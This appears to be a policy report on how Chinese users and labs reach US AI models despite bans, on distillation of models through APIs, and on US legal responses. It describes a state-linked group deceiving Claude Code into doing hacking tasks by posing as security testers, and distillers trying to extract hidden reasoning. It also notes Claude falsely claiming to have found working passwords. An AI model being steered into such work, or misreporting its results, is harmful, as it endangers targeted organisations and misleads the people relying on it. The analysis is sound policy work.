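Anthropic has a country list too, but it also looks at who owns the customer. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Until then, a Beijing company could get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says Anthropic made the change because Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates, and because a subsidiary could use Claude to help its parent build a competing model.

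On November 12, 2026, Anthropic updated the policy. The new text covers companies controlled by individuals from unsupported countries, as well as by other companies, according to CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026). Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing rules.

| Developer | Rule on location | Rule on ownership | Access through cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Country list, which also applies to payment methods | None on its country list | Microsoft's Azure, among others |
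| Anthropic | Country list | Excludes companies under majority control from unsupported countries | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, under the same rules |
| Google | Country list | None on its country list | Its own Vertex AI platform |

In July 2026, Anthropic said it was the only frontier developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Its reasons for the restriction would apply just as well to a Chinese subsidiary that uses GPT or Gemini.

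Cloud companies make these rules harder to enforce. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon handles the sign-up and holds the billing records, so Anthropic needs Amazon's help to identify the customer. On its Gemini API page, Google suggests that people in unlisted countries try Vertex AI, its cloud platform. People in an unlisted country may therefore still be able to use Gemini, although US sanctions apply.

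### Ways around the rules

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese payments company Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries with Azure accounts. Free Press Journal says these practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law.

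People without a foreign employer can go to a reseller. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a market of "transfer stations", businesses that hold accounts in permitted countries, forward customers' requests to the developer and send back the answers. The developer sees the reseller's account and may never learn who wrote the question. Qian found that professors, students, hobbyists and programmers use these services, usually paying 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. She suggests that some operators also make money from logs of customers' conversations, which may be used as training data or obtained by fraudsters.

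Some resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. Restrictions based on ownership do little to stop this unless someone checks who owns the shell companies.

Closing accounts one at a time has little effect on a large reseller. Anthropic says that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that the company banned. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company says that this network mixed requests from a lab copying Claude with those of unrelated customers. (The next section deals with copying.)

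### How common is it?

The best measurements come from academic papers, because researchers often publish their code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code behind papers from two major AI conferences held in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 (23 percent) used at least one unofficial reseller. By following the resellers' addresses to other projects, they found 17 such services in 187 papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where model developers restrict access.

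The 23 percent figure comes from a small sample of researchers, so we can't use it to estimate how many businesses or ordinary users buy from resellers. It also predates Anthropic's ownership rule. Some of these researchers may have wanted a lower price or a way to pay, rather than a way around a country ban.

Customers of resellers don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three resellers, using a method that identifies a model from the way it answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official API, but the versions the three resellers sold under that name scored about 37 percent. Some people who think they have evaded a ban are probably using a cheaper model, so sales by resellers overstate how much access the excluded countries have.

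According to Anthropic's prospectus, between 5 and 7 percent of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers it later judged to have broken its rules. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) puts this at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. But the figure covers customers worldwide and, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, any breach of the usage policy or commercial terms. It could therefore include a customer in Ohio who used Claude for fraud, and it omits customers in excluded countries whom Anthropic never caught.

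Other evidence is weaker. DT Next repeats a claim that tens of thousands of Chinese businesses resell access, but the only count it gives is of six companies in one Beijing office building. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Resellers and Chinese subsidiaries could explain part of that, but so could Singapore's many technology companies.

### State-linked operators

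A government can also use an American model for espionage or propaganda without trying to copy it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

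By Anthropic's account, the operators picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defenses, and divided the attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from examining networks to sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organizations affected.

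Some security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so outsiders could not look for the same group on their own networks or check who was behind the attack. The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to interpret, because Claude could have carried out most of the steps while people did the difficult ones. The group relied mainly on common hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

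These objections give good reason to doubt how independently Claude worked, but little reason to doubt that the campaign happened. If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, its ban on use from China did not keep out a state hacking group. Such a group is harder to spot than a lab copying the model, because spying may take only a few thousand exchanges. Anthropic counted 16 million in the copying campaigns it disclosed in February 2026.

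Google and OpenAI also published threat reports in February 2026. Google said that government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used Gemini for tasks such as researching targets and writing deceptive emails. Google had not yet seen them gain any ability that fundamentally changed the threat, but its report came out four months before Anthropic released Mythos 5. OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a progress report to edit, which suggests that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

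Anthropic stepped up its own enforcement in August and September 2026. According to Vedomosti, it looked for users in unsupported regions, illegal resale and attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and named Russia, China and Iran among the countries concerned.

All three companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Their reports show that state-linked operators get access, but the reports are a poor measure of how often this happens.

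### What identity checks cost

Developers look first for suspicious signs, such as a payment card from an unsupported country or many accounts that behave alike. When most customers are honest, even an accurate filter wrongly flags many of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 10 million accounts and that people in excluded countries use 200,000 of them. A filter that flags 90 percent of those accounts and only 1 percent of the others would correctly flag 180,000 accounts and wrongly flag 98,000.

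A document check can clear many honest users. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government identity document and a live photo of their face, Qian writes. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some organizations to verify an identity document from a supported country before using its more advanced models through the API.

A passport shows citizenship, but these rules mostly concern where people live and who owns their company. In October 2026 a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa said that Anthropic had closed his paid account as soon as he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia made similar complaints, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Anthropic offers its service in New Zealand, and its policy at the time did not mention nationality. The complaints come only from the users,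 and the company had not commented on them. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check, so Anthropic was apparently not banning all citizens of excluded countries.

Travelers can have trouble too. OpenAI warns that customers may get an unsupported-country error even after they return home.

Identity checks also put users' privacy at risk. Anthropic's users upload an identity document and a scan of their face through Persona, an outside company. If someone stole those records, users could not change their faces as they could a password. A journalist or dissident may also have good reason not to attach their legal name to the questions they ask a model.

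The checks also created a market in other people's identities. In Russia, middlemen recruit workers from Central Asia, Belarus and Armenia at building sites and factories to pass Claude's identity check for the real account holders, according to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026). If the real user then commits a crime with the account, the records point to the worker.

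Still, the checks seem to have kept many people out. Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI estimated that nine in ten active Russian accounts had met some restriction by December 1, ranging from a request for documents to a complete block. He also estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the users whom Anthropic asked to verify their identity had succeeded. MWS AI based these estimates on industry contacts, social media and a survey of paying users, which are much weaker evidence than a count of accounts.

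Kopylov also said that more than half of his company's contacts planned to use open Chinese models more over the next three months. Anthropic can't stop them from downloading these models or see what they do with them.

Developers can limit these drawbacks by applying the strictest checks to customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organizations, it could examine each one, which would be impossible with millions of ordinary users. A spy would have to get into an approved organization or deceive Anthropic about who he was. But this approach favors organizations that a developer already knows. A two-person security team at a hospital in Manila would probably struggle to get approval, even if it needed the model more than a large bank did.

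## How much of a model's ability can be copied through its API?

A company that can only query a model can copy many of its skills by collecting its answers and training another model on them. In experiments, this technique, called distillation, has brought much smaller models most of the way to the original's performance in mathematics and programming. It doesn't reproduce the whole model, and the company needs a capable model of its own to start from. A license requirement for exporting weights does not prevent distillation.

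### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student", according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at repairing software. It collects prompts, say 100,000 pieces of faulty code, sends each one to the teacher and saves the answer, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It then discards the bad answers, which is easy for software because the company can run each repair and keep the ones that work. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining answers.

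A language model writes one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In training, the student gets the prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and has to predict the token that comes next. If the prompt is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make this sum smaller:

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − …

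Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one it gives 0.05 adds about 3. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because the student can imitate its steps, while a final answer such as "42" reveals very little about how to solve a hard problem.

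The student can also learn from the teacher without having to imitate its text. The teacher can score answers the student writes, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushes the student toward answers that score well. The teacher can also write thousands of practice problems for the student.

### What the student doesn't get

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything it can do, including things they never thought to test, while someone who distills it through the API gets only what their prompts draw out. If none of those prompts concerns Portuguese tax law, the student model will acquire little of the original model's ability in that subject.

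Someone distilling a model through its API also usually sees only the word the model outputs at each step, not the probabilities it assigned to the candidates, such as 0.6 for "therefore" and 0.3 for "so". A developer distilling its own model can train the student on all the probabilities, which teaches the student more per token.

In rare cases, researchers have recovered actual weights through an API. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using probabilities that the API disclosed at the time. The attack did not recover the other layers, and a developer can block it by disclosing less.

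The teacher's safeguards usually don't carry over to the student. Some are separate classifiers that run on the developer's servers, and a distiller has no reason to train the student on the teacher's refusals. Blocking dangerous questions doesn't fully solve this problem. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that a student trained on harmless programming answers may learn skills also useful for cyberattacks.

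### What controlled experiments have found

In the best-known experiment, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its own reasoning model, R1. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and compared it with a distilled model of the same size.

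| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation closed 78 percent of the gap between R1 and the model trained by reinforcement learning alone in mathematics, 66 percent in programming, but only 43 percent in science. The science questions probably depend more on stored knowledge, and a model one-twentieth the size of R1 can store less of it.

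DeepSeek could read R1's reasoning in full and nobody was trying to stop it, advantages that an API customer often lacks. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A student can sometimes learn from far fewer examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 problems with reasoning generated by a Google model and selected 1,000 of them. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the selection, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Its score on the same mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent, and then to 57 percent when they forced it to think longer. The competition has only 30 questions, so the last gain is two more correct answers. Training on all 59,000 examples gave little more improvement. The student had probably learned most of the mathematics it needed in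 its original training, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length.

Copying can be superficial when the student model lacks the underlying knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and had closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the training data barely covered. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues also found that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from training on long reasoning examples.

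The leading Chinese developers have far larger models than the student models in these experiments, so they don't face the problem of weak students. But nobody has published a comparable experiment at the frontier, which would require training the same huge model with and without the copied data.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning and were using pipelines that also generate data, clean it and train the student model on preferences between answers.

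Anthropic followed on February 23, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports these later counts, which are included in the table.

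| Lab | When | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

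The February total comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Alibaba's alleged campaign was easier to spot because at its peak it sent almost 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or one per account every 100 seconds around the clock.

If each exchange in the February total contained 2,000 tokens, the three labs collected about 32 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $480,000, or less through a reseller. The text would take up about 128 gigabytes, an eighth the size of a trillion-parameter weights file. Limits on outgoing traffic, which slow the theft of weights, don't help here because the text is what customers pay for.

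DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 32 billion tokens would be about 0.2 percent of that, so the labs must have learned most of what their models know elsewhere. But they would use Claude's answers late in training, when a small amount of good data can greatly change a model. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab gained.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against a rubric. It also asked Claude for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. MiniMax concentrated on programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

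### Other people's conversations

A distiller needs realistic prompts and can get them from its own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and kept those answers for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days. These users thought they were talking to Kimi or DeepSeek. Some sent company code and working passwords, including credentials for a Russian government database, according to Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026).

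A lab can also buy saved conversations without querying Claude itself. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude from outside suppliers. It also says MiniMax used a front company to run a reselling service for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and might have trained on what customers typed into it.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the trade in users' conversations is much harder to stop, because the users may have been legitimate. An honest programmer in Osaka who uses Claude through a third-party app would look like any other customer, even if the app's owner later sold the programmer's conversations.

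### How much do Chinese models owe to this?

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, it generally beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but did worse than Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Within a week, American officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

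In September the accusation became an official finding when three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies.

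The timing limits how much of K3 could have come from Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had only about 18 days of access to Fable 5 before it released K3. It could have collected plenty of examples for a late round of training in that time, but it must have built the 2.8-trillion-parameter base model earlier. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for months beforehand.

Anthropic's own account of Fable is less clear. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That might be Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, which Anthropic describes as largely unsuccessful, or it might be the Moonshot case. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, has said Moonshot used the newest version of Claude without permission to develop K3, according to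 Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

The agencies' advisory also contains at least one apparent mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. DeepSeek has updated both models since their first release, so the agencies may have meant the later versions, though they didn't say so.

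There is fairly good evidence that the labs collected a lot of Claude's output. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses and payment methods, found account data that fit the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and heard from other companies that had seen the same users. Outsiders can't check most of this. Even if all of it is true, it doesn't show how much better the labs' models became.

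The only public estimate of the overall effect comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). That would mean distillation saved Chinese companies roughly six to nine months. Chhabra didn't explain how he reached the longer figure, which depends on guessing how Chinese labs would have done without Claude.

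Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It competes with these labs, and it supports export controls on chips. If Chinese models are good because their developers copied American ones, their success is weaker evidence that the controls have failed. But Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which suggests that it believes its own claim.

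Independent analysts mostly give distillation a smaller role. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes R1's efficiency gains mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot did its own work on groups of cooperating AI agents. He expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress but not end it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefits are very uneven. In his view, a lab with no training program for a skill can quickly gain a lot by copying the leader in it, but most distillation is fairly harmless cleanup of existing data.

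An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's questions about the allegations against them. In the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in its base model's training, but that web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, and it weakens evidence based on similarities between models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. If he meant that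 the Chinese models write like American ones or call themselves Claude, they could have picked that up from the web.

China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that both countries do it routinely, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The denial is hard to believe because Chinese researchers have published accounts of doing this. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found the practice throughout.

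The ministry is right that distillation is common. American developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and one of them, Thinking Machines, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had given K2.5's weights away, while Claude's terms forbid using it to train a competitor without permission. American developers have also been accused of training on pirated books, which makes their complaint look hypocritical to many people but doesn't affect whether the copying happened.

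### What developers can do about it

One defense is to find distillers and close their accounts. The American agencies suggest looking for accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that hit their usage limit almost immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Thousands of variations on a prompt from hundreds of accounts reveal a distiller where a single prompt rarely would, so developers also share information with one another and with cloud companies.

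Another defense is to hide the teacher model's reasoning and show customers only a summary. Distillers respond by trying to trick the model into repeating the hidden text. OpenAI tested its models against automated attackers that tried this, and says their average success rate fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated safeguards.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. A classifier now blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and new accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier replies in a conversation. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since September 24. Anthropic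 says fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests gets blocked by mistake, though some developers had to update their software.

The reduction is probably real, but the figure covers only the reasoning extraction that Anthropic can see on its own platform. Distillers also spread their requests among other providers. Zhipu reportedly gave up on Fable 5 when the safeguards spoiled its results, then turned to an older Claude model and one from another developer. Anthropic also says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defenses, so the figure doesn't show how well they would withstand one.

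Even a 99 percent cut might leave plenty of examples to improve one narrow skill, though it would hinder a lab that wanted to copy many skills at once. A campaign that had been collecting reasoning from 13 million exchanges would still get it from 130,000, or 130 times as many examples as the *s1* experiment used.

Even when the reasoning is hidden, a distiller can still train on the answers, such as working computer code, or use the teacher model to grade the student model's work. To make the answers less useful to distillers, the agencies suggest that developers vary the style of the answers, show less reasoning or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Mistakes with these measures do more harm than wrongly closing an account. A wrongly suspected hospital would get worse answers without knowing it, so it would have no reason to complain.

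Klein has said that stopping this kind of copying completely is very hard but slowing it is worth the effort. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) offers a more pessimistic view of relying on engineering. It argues that even defenses that make copying much more expensive, or the copies much worse, are unlikely to remove the incentive to try.

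## What legal measures have been proposed against copying through APIs?

American law has no rule specifically against copying a model through its API. A developer that catches a distiller can close the distiller's accounts and perhaps sue. Since April 2026 the White House and members of Congress have proposed ways to identify and punish the foreign companies involved, but by early December Congress had not passed any of the bills. BIS does not appear to have put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

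### Why existing law fits badly

A customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract with Anthropic. But the contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may not have. Even when the lab opened the accounts itself, Anthropic has to identify who is behind the false names, prove how much the copying cost it, and collect the money, probably in China.

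The contract may not be enforceable either. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from copying users' posts, because X did not own the copyright in them. A distiller could try the same defense. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright law requires a human author, and the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. A copyright claim would also be awkward for developers being sued by writers and artists over the data used to train their models.

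Trade-secret law is also hard to use against distillation, because a model's answers are usually not trade secrets and a developer would struggle to prove that a rival model got its abilities from them, according to *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The developer has a better claim if the distiller used deceptive prompts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which the developer tries to keep secret. It could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

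Opening thousands of accounts under false names may also violate the federal hacking law, but the defendants are abroad, so prosecutors would face the same difficulty as with a foreign thief.

### The White House memorandum

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum on distillation, numbered NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The administration promised to share information about these campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on defenses and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign companies accountable.

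The memorandum is a policy statement and binds nobody outside the government. It came with no sanctions (The Next Web) and named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI partly fulfilled the promise about defenses. The promise of accountability has so far led mostly to threats. Fedasiuk writes that on July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". As of early December, the Treasury did not appear to have sanctioned any of them for distillation.

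### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would require the State Department to determine within 180 days which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The department would also have to identify foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get around developers' location rules, as many resellers serving China do.

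The bill defines an attack as the unauthorized extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around an access control, such as a block on users in China
- use false or unauthorized credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the answers

Officials could infer why the queries were made from circumstances such as many accounts acting together, queries concentrated on one skill, or timing that matches another model's development.

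Under the definition, training that follows the developer's terms or has its permission is not an attack, so the developer largely decides which distillation is lawful. If one American company allowed customers to train on its model's answers and another forbade it, a Shenzhen startup that trained on both models' answers would be attacking only the second. The definition also refers to "querying", so it does not clearly cover a lab that only buys records of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did.

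The State Department would publish the offenders' names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List for up to five years. The president could choose to freeze their American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. The committee of agencies that manages the Entity List would vote on whether to add offenders and their at least half-owned affiliates to it.

As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks after the State Department finishes its assessment. The assessment is due within 180 days and the vote within 210, so the first vote might cover only about a month of conduct. Moonshot's alleged copying of Claude Fable 5 would not trigger a vote, although BIS could still list Moonshot under its existing powers.

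The bill's original text would punish some companies after they copy a model but would not require a license to query one. So FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, overstates the text's effect when it says the bill closes a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on April 22, so some of these details may have changed. The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. 虎嗅网's summary says the House passed it, but the article itself mentions only the committee. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

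Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment for that package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. H.R. 8283 was not among them. If it does not pass by January 3, its supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The unanimous committee vote suggests Democrats would not object to the idea itself.

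### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Two House members, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, proposed a milder measure in October 2026. Their AI Cyber Defense Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, 180 days to work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. It would also set up a roundtable on using AI to defend important infrastructure. The bill went to the House Science Committee, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*.

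*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), published before the bill was introduced, describes it as dealing with attackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Korea Times adds Cuba. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay six to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, then overtake it if the American market faltered. He gave no source for the percentages.

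The bill contains no penalties, so it would give distillers no new reason to stop. Its definition could still be useful, because NIST would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers rely on, and Congress could later use that distinction in a law with penalties. Following a published standard might also help a developer convince a court that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

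### Would the Entity List stop the queries?

In April the House committee on competition with China called for Commerce to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List and for cases of distillation to be referred to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

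BIS did list a Singapore unit of Alibaba, another company accused of distillation, on November 23, but because of the risk that the unit would divert chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS also listed the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and five other firms. Alibaba denies that the unit ever diverted restricted chips and says it will pursue "all legal avenues", according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

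The Entity List restricts only exports, so it does not forbid a developer from answering a listed lab's questions unless API access counts as an export. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, yet Anthropic says Zhipu was still copying Claude in June and July 2026. Because Zhipu was already listed, the threat of listing could no longer deter it.

A listing mostly affects the lab's supply of chips, equipment and software. A lab based in China already needs a license for the best American chips, so a listing makes more difference for weaker chips and for ordinary products that the lab could previously buy freely. The lab can still download published software.

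How much a listing adds also depends on how BIS writes it. When BIS listed Megaspeed, it left out the "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the restrictions to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that without it the listing would do essentially nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia's AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. A lab listed in the same way might still be able to buy less powerful ones.

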